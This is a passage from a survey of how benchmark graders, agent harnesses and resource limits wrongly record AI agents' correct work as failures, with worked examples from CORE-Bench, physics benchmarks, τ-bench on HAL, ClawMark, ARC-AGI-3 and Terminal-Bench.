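The overall rate also depends on who does the labelling. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude Sonnet labelled 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 13.5%, and the two human groups 13.5% and 20.2%. The human groups agreed only moderately with each other (κ = 0.59) and less with the models. This set was harder than average because it includes every run on which the models disagreed. Still, the published interval reflects only the sampling of runs, not the disagreement among labellers.

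The judging models found more false rejections when they had screenshots. GPT-5.5 found 14 with screenshots and 8 without, and Claude Sonnet found 10 with and 6 without. A text log may record that the agent clicked a button without showing what happened next. An audit that relies on text alone will probably attribute too many failures to agents.

### CORE-Bench: a new harness and a new grading

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% in two steps, though Anthropic reports the rise as a single change. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, describes the steps from the perspective of HAL, the leaderboard that had published the 42% score. HAL had used its own agent harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic then ran the model in Claude Code and told HAL about errors in the grading. HAL spent three days checking the results.

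With Claude Code and the original grading, the score was 78%. Correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The new harness therefore added 36 percentage points and the regrading 17. The split might have been different if the grading had been corrected first, but Kapoor doesn't report what the corrections would have added to the CORE-Agent run.

The effect of the harness varied greatly between models, all under the original grading:

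| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 scored 9 points higher than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent but 36 points lower with Claude Code. HAL's results page, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, also lists a score of 33% for Opus 4.5 in a general-purpose harness. Kapoor was unsure why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. In either case, the original score of 42% was a poor measure of what Opus 4.5 could do, even on the tasks that HAL had graded correctly.

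The grading errors included a statistical one. The code behind a published paper can give slightly different results from run to run. To allow for this, the benchmark's creators ran each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. The usual formula is

x̄ ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*),

where x̄ is the mean of the *n* runs, *s* is their standard deviation and *t* depends on *n*. For three runs, this comes to x̄ ± 4.97*s*. If the runs gave 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, then *s* is 0.1 and the grader accepts anything from about 95.6 to 96.6. But if the code gives exactly 96.124991 every time, *s* is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent that reports 96.12 then fails. The grader was strictest where the experiment was most reproducible, and a minimum tolerance would have prevented this.

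Other tasks had instructions with more than one reasonable interpretation. HAL checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand on the eight tasks with either kind of fault and marked them all correct. It removed a ninth task because the original paper's code downloaded a dataset from a link that no longer worked. Before the link broke, the creators had checked by hand that each paper's results could be reproduced.

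These counts are slightly inconsistent. HAL's *Claude Code* results page gives the score before regrading as 77.78%, which fits 35 of 45 tasks. Adding eight passes and removing one task would give 43 of 44, or 98%, but Kapoor reports 95% and two remaining failures. Perhaps one of the eight had already passed. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Kapoor also explains that nobody had noticed the errors earlier because the best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new. Most failures were genuine, so the few unfair ones didn't stand out. Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a correct method that differed slightly from the one the creators had expected, and the automatic grader marked the solution as a failure. As agents improve, they have fewer genuine failures, so faulty tasks account for a growing share of the failures that remain.

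### Correct answers in an unlisted form

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) audited a more lenient kind of answer matching. Six models had searched a collection of synthetic financial documents to answer 41 questions. The grader passed a text answer if it contained the reference answer or a listed alternative, and a numerical answer if any number in it was close enough to the reference.

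The grader could still reject a correct answer because of its format, such as a date in digits when the reference spelled out the month, "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", or a company's stock symbol instead of its legal name. Sánchez wrote a new matcher that accepts these variants. It changed the verdict on 46 of roughly 1,470 runs, always from fail to pass.

Those changes could only turn failures into passes, as Sánchez points out, because the matcher only added accepted forms. A blind review gives better evidence of the grader's errors. Sánchez judged 84 answers without knowing which model had written them or how the grader had marked them. All 25 passes were correct. Of 34 rejected answers that an automatic second check had marked as correct, 30 deserved to pass. This suggests that the grader's errors were mostly rejections of correct answers, although a sample of 25 passes can't rule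 out a false acceptance rate of up to about 13%, and Sánchez was the only human reviewer.

One question had a worse fault. Its reference answer included a detail the question hadn't asked for. Of the 36 runs on this question, 12 passed, all by models from three companies, because their answers happened to include the detail. The other three companies' models scored zero. The grader gave the same verdicts every time it ran, so repeating the grading would not have revealed that the gap between the companies was an artefact of the reference answer.

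### Expert regrading of physics questions

Mathematical answers are harder to match than dates, because one quantity can have many correct formulas. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models that physicists found useful in their work had such low scores on physics benchmarks. The benchmark questions have definite answers and are much simpler to grade than long agent tasks.

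GPT-5.6 Sol answered 502 questions from four benchmarks. The original graders rejected its answers to 250 of them, and physics PhD students reviewed all of these. A case counted as a benchmark error if the question or the reference answer was defective, and as a grader error if both were sound but the grader had rejected a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Rejected | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
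|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 failures (5%) were the model's fault. Most of the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules. PHYBench measures how much the model's formula must change to become the reference formula. For the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*, the model answered *P*/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the model scored zero.

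The benchmark errors include a question from HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, that asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two angles between stars. The reference answer is −√2, which can't be right because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector but gives no distance, speed or times. The model replied that there wasn't enough information to determine this, and the grader failed it for not choosing 33 nanoseconds.

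Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and chose different categories for 56 of them, which a third review then settled. In 34 of the 56, the reviewers disagreed only about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. The reviewers had seen an AI-written preliminary review of each question, which may have made them agree more often.

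Ansari and colleagues also report much higher scores after their corrections, but these scores need more careful interpretation than the error counts. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% (about 96 of 202 questions) to 78.7% after the researchers removed 86 defective questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit. Ninety-six correct answers out of the remaining 116 would already be 83%, so the removals alone could explain the whole rise. Nobody checked whether the questions that the model passed had similar defects.

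CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, provides a cleaner comparison. Experts checked every question regardless of how the model had done, repaired 29 and removed only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% on the original questions to 87.2% on the revised set, with the same grading method.

The largest jump among the expert-written benchmarks was on CritPt, a set of research-level questions, where GPT-5.6 Sol went from 32.3% to 87.5%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this to grading, because the model scored 82.6% under their procedure before they repaired any questions. However, the 32.3% came from Artificial Analysis, which runs the questions without an agent harness, while Ansari and colleagues ran the model in OpenAI's Codex with tools. Some of the gain may therefore be a harness effect, as on CORE-Bench, but not all of it, since Gemini 3.1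 Pro had no tools and still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. CritPt's makers have since released a revised version.

### Research projects graded by rubric

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) cites this regrading as a precedent for checking its own, much harder benchmark. Forty-two physicists turned their research projects into 56 tasks. An agent receives the kind of brief a lab head might give a new researcher and must produce numerical results and a scientific paper. Test scripts compare the numbers with reference values. A reviewing agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, then reads the paper and the transcript and applies the physicist's rubric. A run passes only if it satisfies every test and every rubric criterion marked as essential, so one faulty check can fail good work.

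The physicists examined all three of GPT-6 Astra's runs on each of their tasks and explained why the model had failed, and a central team of physicists rechecked their reports. Nine of the 168 runs had been wrongly graded as failures. Correcting them raised the number of passes from 25 to 34, and the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

The causes varied. In one run, the agent's paper gave the correct energy, but the software that converted the page to text dropped the minus sign. In another, correct calculations ended in an error because the task had requested too large a grid. A third run lost marks because the instruction left a convention ambiguous. A fault in a task can also recur on every attempt. All three runs on a task about optical tweezers, which hold atoms in place with laser light, were wrongly marked as failures.

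The nine wrong verdicts are 6% of the 143 failures recorded on FrontierPhysics, compared with 15% in the computer-use audit and 95% in the physics regrading. This share depends on how often the model really fails, so the low figure doesn't show that FrontierPhysics has the best graders. Its tasks are so hard that most of GPT-6 Astra's attempts were real failures, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol could answer nearly all of the sound questions in the regrading study, so few of its recorded failures were real. On FrontierPhysics, more than a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's successes had been wrongly recorded as failures.

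You et al. repaired the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected runs. GPT-6 Astra then scored 19.6%, close to the 20.2% from the manual corrections. This supports the physicists' judgement of which failures were unfair.

As a positive control for the rubrics, the reviewing agent also graded the physicists' own papers or manuscripts for 33 tasks, and these scored 96.2% on average. Like a passing reference solution, this result is only weak evidence that work taking another approach will be graded correctly. In one battery-modelling task, the reviewing agent penalised runs for omitting measured curves that the instruction had forbidden them to download.

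The manual audit covered only GPT-6 Astra, so You and colleagues could not correct the other models' scores in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the benchmark with 27.4%, but nobody knows how many of its failures were also unfair.

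## Harness software that loses or misgrades runs

Even when a task is fair and its grading rule is correct, the software that connects them to the agent can record a false failure. Reviewers can't find these faults by reading the task, though they can find a vague instruction or an overly strict test that way.

### Between the model and the grader

Some harness faults prevent the agent from doing the task. If the harness deletes the oldest messages to keep a growing conversation within the model's context limit, it may delete the task instructions, and the agent will carry on without them. If a tool's description gives an option the wrong name, a model that follows the description will make calls that fail. If the harness recognises only one way of writing a tool call, it may ignore a valid call written another way. In each case, the grader correctly records that the task wasn't done, but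 the harness caused the failure.

Other faults are in the evaluation harness, which may store a 0 when the grader crashes or never start the grader. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found a related fault while connecting more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor. Each benchmark needs an adapter, a program that translates its tasks into Harbor's format. The grader for GAIA2, a benchmark with simulated events, waits for certain events that the adapter never triggered, so runs timed out whatever the agent did. This affected all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human reviewers, even though every adapter goes through a three-stage review. Shi and colleagues also compare average scores on the original and adapted benchmarks, but an average can hide a fault that affects only some tasks.

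A positive control could have exposed the GAIA2 fault, because a reference solution would presumably have timed out too. The same control wouldn't expose a misread tool call, because a reference solution normally runs without a model or an agent harness.

Testing the agent harness requires a different control. *AGENTBUG-SMITH* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collected 200 reproducible bugs from open-source agent harnesses. The system accepts a bug only if a test fails on the old code in the way the bug report describes and passes on the repaired code. The test must run the harness's real code, but it may replace the model with a stand-in that returns prepared replies, in which case the model can't have caused the failure.

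Evaluators could do something similar by writing a series of correct replies for a task, sending them through the agent harness in place of a model's, and requiring the run to pass. This would test the parser, the tools and how the run ends, but not whether a real model understands the prompt. The 200 bugs don't show how often such faults distort benchmark scores, because Cheng and colleagues took them from agent projects' bug reports, not from evaluations.

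### The airline runs that were never graded

Liu measured how much a fault of this kind changed the scores on HAL. HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both Tool-Calling, an agent harness written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, HAL's own general-purpose harness. Liu looked at the 41 of the 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. On these, the Generalist's published accuracy was 13 points lower than Tool-Calling's overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. Readers could easily take this gap as evidence that a general-purpose agent is worse at these tasks.

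But the Generalist often exited before its runs could be graded. The grader scored only 51% of its runs, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's, and HAL stored the rest as failures. The Generalist's ungraded runs contain a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agent hadn't run out of steps.

Liu worked this out from HAL's published logs, without running an agent. τ-bench's grader adds the reference solution's actions to the list of actions the agent took, because it carries out the solution in the agent's own environment. That practice also caused the database-reset fault that Chen found. Liu compared the list with the tool calls in the model's output. Any action without a matching call had to come from the grader, which showed that grading had taken place. The 51% comes from a corrected audit, since Liu's first one looked for these actions only at the end of each record and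 missed 73 Generalist runs that had them in the middle.

Liu then replayed the agent's tool calls on a clean database and applied the benchmark's grading rule to every run. The Generalist's accuracy across all its runs rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's barely changed. The 13-point gap between them on the nine shared models became a tie.

| Model | Generalist, as published | Generalist, every run graded | Tool-Calling, every run graded |
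|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, though by three points or less for five of them. With 40 to 82 Generalist runs per model, gaps that small are weak evidence of a real difference. The two harnesses also have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the prompt while the Generalist has to open a file to read it. The tie removes the evidence that being general-purpose lowers scores by 13 points, but it doesn't show that these differences between the harnesses have no effect.

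The replay also seems reliable. On runs the grader had already scored, the replay matched the grader's result for 97% of the Tool-Calling runs and 84% of the Generalist's. In almost all the Generalist disagreements, the grader had passed the run and the replay failed it, so the corrected figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Passes that an idle agent could have earned

Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. An agent that does nothing passes these, as it does τ-bench's impossible tasks. The same grading rule applies to both harnesses, so it is fair to count these passes when comparing them. But the passes are weak evidence that the Generalist handled the customer's request well.

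Tasks that require a change to the database provide better evidence, because an agent that leaves the database unchanged fails them. On these tasks, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The rise came from 23 ungraded runs that HAL had recorded as failures. The agent had solved the task in each of them, since its tool calls include the required change. Across all 613 Generalist runs in the comparison, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, or roughly 80 extra passes, so these 23 runs account for between a quarter and a third of the gain.

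Leaving out the ungraded runs would have overstated the Generalist's accuracy. It passed 30% of all runs, and the grader had scored 51% of runs, so its accuracy on the graded runs alone was about 0.30 / 0.51 = 0.59, compared with 0.43 when every run is graded. The graded runs weren't a random sample, because whether the grader ran depended on what the agent had done.

### Costs and action lists

HAL's logs contained two more errors. Its logging software could record one model call twice, once in a wrapper and again in the program the wrapper used to contact the model, and HAL added both records to the total. It reported exactly double the true usage in 70 of 134 runs and the correct usage in 46. For example, it listed a cost of $149.98 for running Claude Opus 4.1 with Tool-Calling at a high reasoning setting, but the real cost was $74.99. Both are believable prices for 50 airline tasks. Because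 HAL doubled only some of the costs, the error also distorted cost comparisons between agents.

The other error is that HAL stored the reference actions, which Liu used to detect grading, as the agent's own. They appear in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public records of airline runs. In 58 of those records, the agent made no tool calls, yet the complete reference solution appears. Someone who saw such a record beside a score of 0 could easily conclude that the grader had rejected a correct solution.

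### A regrade of the wrong environment

Benchmark maintainers sometimes improve a grader and regrade old recordings with it, so that old and new scores remain comparable. τ²-bench includes a command for this. Liu tested the command with four versions of the grading software and found that it could introduce new errors.

Some of the telecom recordings come from a "solo" mode, which has no simulated customer and lets the agent use the customer's tools as well as its own. The regrading command rebuilds the environment and repeats the recorded tool calls. It identifies solo recordings by checking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command treated them as ordinary recordings and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools.

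Every call to one of those tools then returned a message that the tool didn't exist. A recent release had made the replay more lenient so that old files would still work after tools changed, so the command issued a warning for each call and continued without making the recorded changes. It finished without an error and printed scores 59 to 82 percentage points lower, including one that fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file from the agent with the recognised name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drop.

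Even a correct regrade can change a ranking. τ²-bench's maintainers announced that a set of fixes would make banking scores not comparable across releases, and published the scores from before and after. Liu confirmed that the fixes turned no passes into failures in the runs tested, but they reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs on the leaderboard and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. An earlier release had changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without warning that scores might not be comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

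### The maintainers' response and Liu's checks

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026, after HAL had archived its code repository in July. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three, and HAL added notes to its leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as lower bounds that aren't directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. HAL also warned about the doubled costs and told users to remove the reference actions before studying what an agent did. The published scores and logs are unchanged, so anyone who downloaded them earlier may never see the notes.

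By 3 November, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports. An outside contributor had written a fix for the solo-mode check, but the maintainers had not yet merged it.

Liu's most useful proposal is to publish the share of runs that reached the grader beside every score. If *a* is the recorded accuracy over all runs and *g* is the share graded, and the grader's verdicts are right, then the accuracy with every run graded must be between

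*a* and *a* + (1 − *g*).

The Generalist's range is 0.30 to 0.79, which is too wide to support any conclusion about a 13-point gap. Readers could have seen this without decrypting any logs.

The graded share only shows that the grader ran, though. It would not have revealed the error in the telecom files, which the command graded in full but in the wrong environment. For that kind of error, Liu recommends recording the grader and task data versions with every score, and listing every verdict that a regrade changes. The command should also stop with an error if too many replayed calls return something different from the original, a check that would have caught the telecom error immediately.

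Liu's other checks deal with the logs. Evaluators should count each model call once and print the ratio between the raw and corrected totals, since a ratio of exactly two almost certainly means double counting. Every logged action should be labeled as coming from the agent, the simulated user or the grader. Corrections should be in a file inside the downloadable archive, so that anyone who downloads the data also gets them.

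Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because many share the same conditions, but two leaderboards are too few to show how common the errors are. Even so, every leaderboard could publish the share of runs it graded with little effort. Liu cites a survey of 50 code repositories for agent research in which none reported its failed or skipped runs.

### A fault or a poor fit

The Generalist had completed those 23 tasks, and the software failed to check the result, which is clearly a fault. But an agent harness can also work as its developers intended and still suit some models badly. Its prompts may confuse some models, or its way of editing files may be unlike anything a model saw in training.

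The scripted control helps separate harness failures from model failures. If flawless replies in the format the harness requires are still recorded as a failure, the software or the task is at fault. If those replies pass but a real model does badly, the harness may be a poor fit for that model, or the task may be too hard for it.

Some failures depend on both the model and the harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of bug reports in which certain failures occurred only when a particular model's behaviour was combined with a particular harness's way of reading replies. A script would miss these unless it happened to contain that behaviour. A reasonable rule is to attribute the failure to the harness if the model's reply was valid under its instructions. If the model broke a clearly stated format, the failure is at least partly the model's, although it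 may reveal little about whether the model could have done the underlying work.

### Crossing models with harnesses

An evaluator can also look for a poor fit by running several models with several harnesses on the same tasks. A model that does badly with every harness is a likely cause of the failures, as is a harness that does badly with every model. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with four models and four general-purpose harnesses on six benchmarks, running each task four times. One model missed two of the benchmarks because it couldn't process images. With some additional conditions, the study covers 52,168 runs. Every harness had the same tool permissions and resource limits but kept its own prompts, conversation handling and stopping rules.

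They recorded whether each run ended properly separately from whether it solved the task. For run *i*, *N<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the run ended normally, and *V<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if it left a result that the grader could use. Otherwise they are 0. Over *n* runs,

valid completion rate = (1/*n*) Σ *N<sub>i</sub>V<sub>i</sub>*.

On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents choose skills and produce files, the model MiniMax M3 scored 36.4 out of 100 with Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent harness. Just over a third of its runs were valid completions. A valid completion can still fail the task, but these averaged about 95, so the low overall score came mostly from runs that never delivered a usable result. The other runs might not have scored 95 if they had completed, since they may have involved harder tasks, but 36.4 is still a poor measure of what MiniMax M3 can do.

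The rate can also be high when something is badly wrong. The table gives average scores on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days.

| Harness | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K2.7 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 69.6 | 70.4 | 63.6 |
| DeepAgents | 54.8 | 58.7 | 52.7 |
| Pi CLI | 62.6 | 11.9 | 52.6 |
| Codex CLI | 58.5 | 12.0 | 61.2 |

On ClawMark, Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 with Pi CLI and Codex CLI but 70 with OpenCode, so it can evidently do much of the work. The other two models did well with Pi CLI and Codex CLI, so the problem arises only when Kimi is combined with one of these harnesses. Yet Kimi's valid completion rate was 100% with Codex CLI and 99% with Pi CLI, compared with 88% with OpenCode and 53% with DeepAgents. An evaluator who looked only for crashes and missing results would have considered the two bad pairings the healthiest.

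Zhang and colleagues checked the logs for an explanation and found that in some runs, Kimi's reasoning indicated that it was about to act, but the reply contained neither a tool call nor visible text. This happened in 40.5% of the runs with Pi CLI, 6.75% of those with Codex CLI, and none with the other two harnesses. It can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected runs with the same harness. The cause is still unknown, so we can't say whether the low scores come from a fault or from a poor fit between the model and the harness. Either way, the score of 12 isn't evidence that Kimi K2.7 can't do this work.

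Changing the harness can also reverse the ranking of two models. On a set of 45 SWE-bench tasks, with Codex CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 36% and MiniMax M3 solved 31%. With OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 32% and MiniMax M3 solved 63%.

Shi and colleagues, on the other hand, found that the harness matters much less than the model. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they estimated that the effects of the models spanned a range of 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the effects of the harnesses spanned 0.087, about a fifth as much.

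The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The models in Shi and colleagues' study ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so large differences between them are unsurprising. Each model also ran with only Terminus-2 and its own developer's harness, which leaves out combinations such as Kimi with Codex CLI. An average effect for each harness can also hide a very poor result with one model. The harness is probably a minor concern when comparing a very strong model with a very weak one, but a serious concern when interpreting a single low score.

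### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to an announcement by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

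The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI had pointed this out in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had long conversations summarised instead of cut off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

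ARC Prize created its own "Provider Adapter" harness with these features, and it now reports both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Extra reasoning apparently helped a great deal when the model had to keep reconstructing its understanding, but hardly at all when it could remember. With the standard harness, the model scored higher with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because without private reasoning it put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept.

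Under the earlier distinction, this is a poor fit rather than a fault, because the standard harness worked as its designers had intended and openly described.

### One system or an isolated model

OpenAI argues that evaluations nearly always measure a model together with its settings, harness and prompts, and that evaluations should use the settings people use in practice. Its models keep their reasoning in training and in its products, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures something few customers will encounter. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the score to the combination, but they aim to study the harness as well as the model.

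ARC Prize wants to isolate the model as far as possible, so its standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. This makes comparisons easier, and ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also worries that the people who build a harness may be supplying some of the intelligence. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness made by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

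The Duke result is a strong argument against harnesses tailored to particular games, but keeping a model's reasoning and summarising long conversations are general features that contain no advice about how to play. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its scores, though that matters less now that ARC Prize has run the adapter itself and found an even larger effect on a newer model.

Using the same interface for every model can still favor some of them. Deleting earlier reasoning, for example, handicaps models that learned to rely on it more than models that didn't. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked some features. Agents need some harness to play the games, so even the condition ARC Prize calls standard involves a choice about how much help to give.

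Both scores are useful if readers know which is which. The 70.3% indicates how well GPT-6.2 Astra plays when it remembers only what it chooses to write down. The model learned the games efficiently with the adapter, so the 70.3% isn't evidence that it can't. A buyer choosing an agent would care more about the 100%, provided the product handles memory the way the adapter does.

Readers can easily confuse scores from the standard harness with scores from the adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second matches the adapter's results. With the standard harness for both models, the rise would be from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

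## Time, memory and network limits that end runs early

Evaluators also decide how much memory, processor time and clock time each run may use. An agent can be close to a correct solution when it reaches one of these limits, or when the model service or the network stops responding. The results table then usually shows a 0, the same score given to an agent that had no idea what to do.

### How a run gets cut short

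A container has two memory settings: the amount the system reserves for it and a hard limit at which the system kills it. If the evaluator sets both to the same figure, a brief spike can kill the container while the agent is still working. A build can also exhaust the memory by running too many jobs in parallel, as happened in a Terminal-Bench task called caffe-cifar-10. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, fixed this by limiting the number of processor cores visible to the build. Z.ai also repaired the environments in other ways, such as installing a system package whose absence had crashed the agent. Together, these repairs raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.4% to 57.9%, before Z.ai changed any instructions.

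A wall-clock limit includes the time an agent spends waiting for the model. Nguyen measured how fast a server with four graphics cards could run a 31-billion-parameter model. It generated about 36 tokens (words or parts of words) per second with one request at a time, and about 9 per second for each request with eight long requests at once. Over an eight-minute run, each agent would get roughly 17,000 tokens at the faster speed and 4,400 at the slower one, before subtracting the time that tools take. Nguyen suspects that the server had run out of room to store earlier prompts, so such a large drop may not be typical. Still, running more tasks in parallel to save time may greatly reduce the number of tokens each agent can generate before the limit.

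The model service can also fail outright. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of companies that host open models, in which Epoch deliberately scored service errors as wrong answers. Several companies rejected requests to GLM-4.6 for exceeding a rate limit, and their scores fell substantially. Others returned empty or truncated replies. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that GLM-4.6 was worse than it is.

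Tasks can also break when something they rely on outside the container changes. The first version of Terminal-Bench had a task called download-youtube, and a working solution could stop working the next day because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots (Terminal-Bench, 2025, announcing version 2.0). Version 2.0 had the same kind of problem. By May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) had found that nine of its 89 tasks relied on something external that had since changed.

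These failures are hard to spot afterwards because the grader often runs anyway. Terminal-Bench grades whatever a timed-out agent left behind, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of those runs pass. The rest get a 0, the same score as a wrong answer. Evaluators may also score an error as a 0. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists five Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests timed out in every condition, with both agent harnesses it compares. It kept these tasks in the total, and on SWE-bench Lite it marked some failed installations as failures. The five timeouts don't affect the comparison between the harnesses, but they could make both scores too low.

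### Anthropic's six resource settings

Anthropic measured the effect of resource limits after noticing that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the scores differed because Anthropic's system killed a container the moment it exceeded the resources listed for the task, whereas the leaderboard's provider allowed containers to exceed them temporarily.

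Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the listed resources to no cap, with the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As listed, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times the listed amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

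Between strict enforcement and three times the listed resources, the table shows infrastructure errors falling by 3.7 points but successes rising by only about 2. If every run is counted as a success, an infrastructure error or an ordinary failure, ordinary failures must have risen by nearly 2 points. Many of the runs that no longer crashed therefore failed anyway, and according to Anthropic's data, most of the crashed runs would not have reached a correct solution.

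Going from three times the resources to no cap reduced infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points but raised successes by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided an infrastructure error had passed, more than 2 points of the gain would have to come from runs that had previously failed for other reasons. The extra memory and processing power made some tasks easier. Anthropic gives no significance test for this step alone, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

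Other Claude models showed the same pattern to varying degrees. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

### Why more is not simply fairer

Anthropic's example of a task that becomes easier with more memory is bn-fit-modify, which involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

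The limit therefore affects which models pass, because a tight one favors agents that write lean code and a loose one favors agents that use heavy tools well. Anthropic considers both reasonable to test, provided the evaluator reports the setting. It is also hard to say whether the crash during installation is the infrastructure's fault or the agent's. We would expect an engineer on a small machine to notice the shortage and try something lighter, but an agent can't do that once its container has crashed.

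Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher hard limit for each task. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in use, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a hard limit of three times the listed resources.

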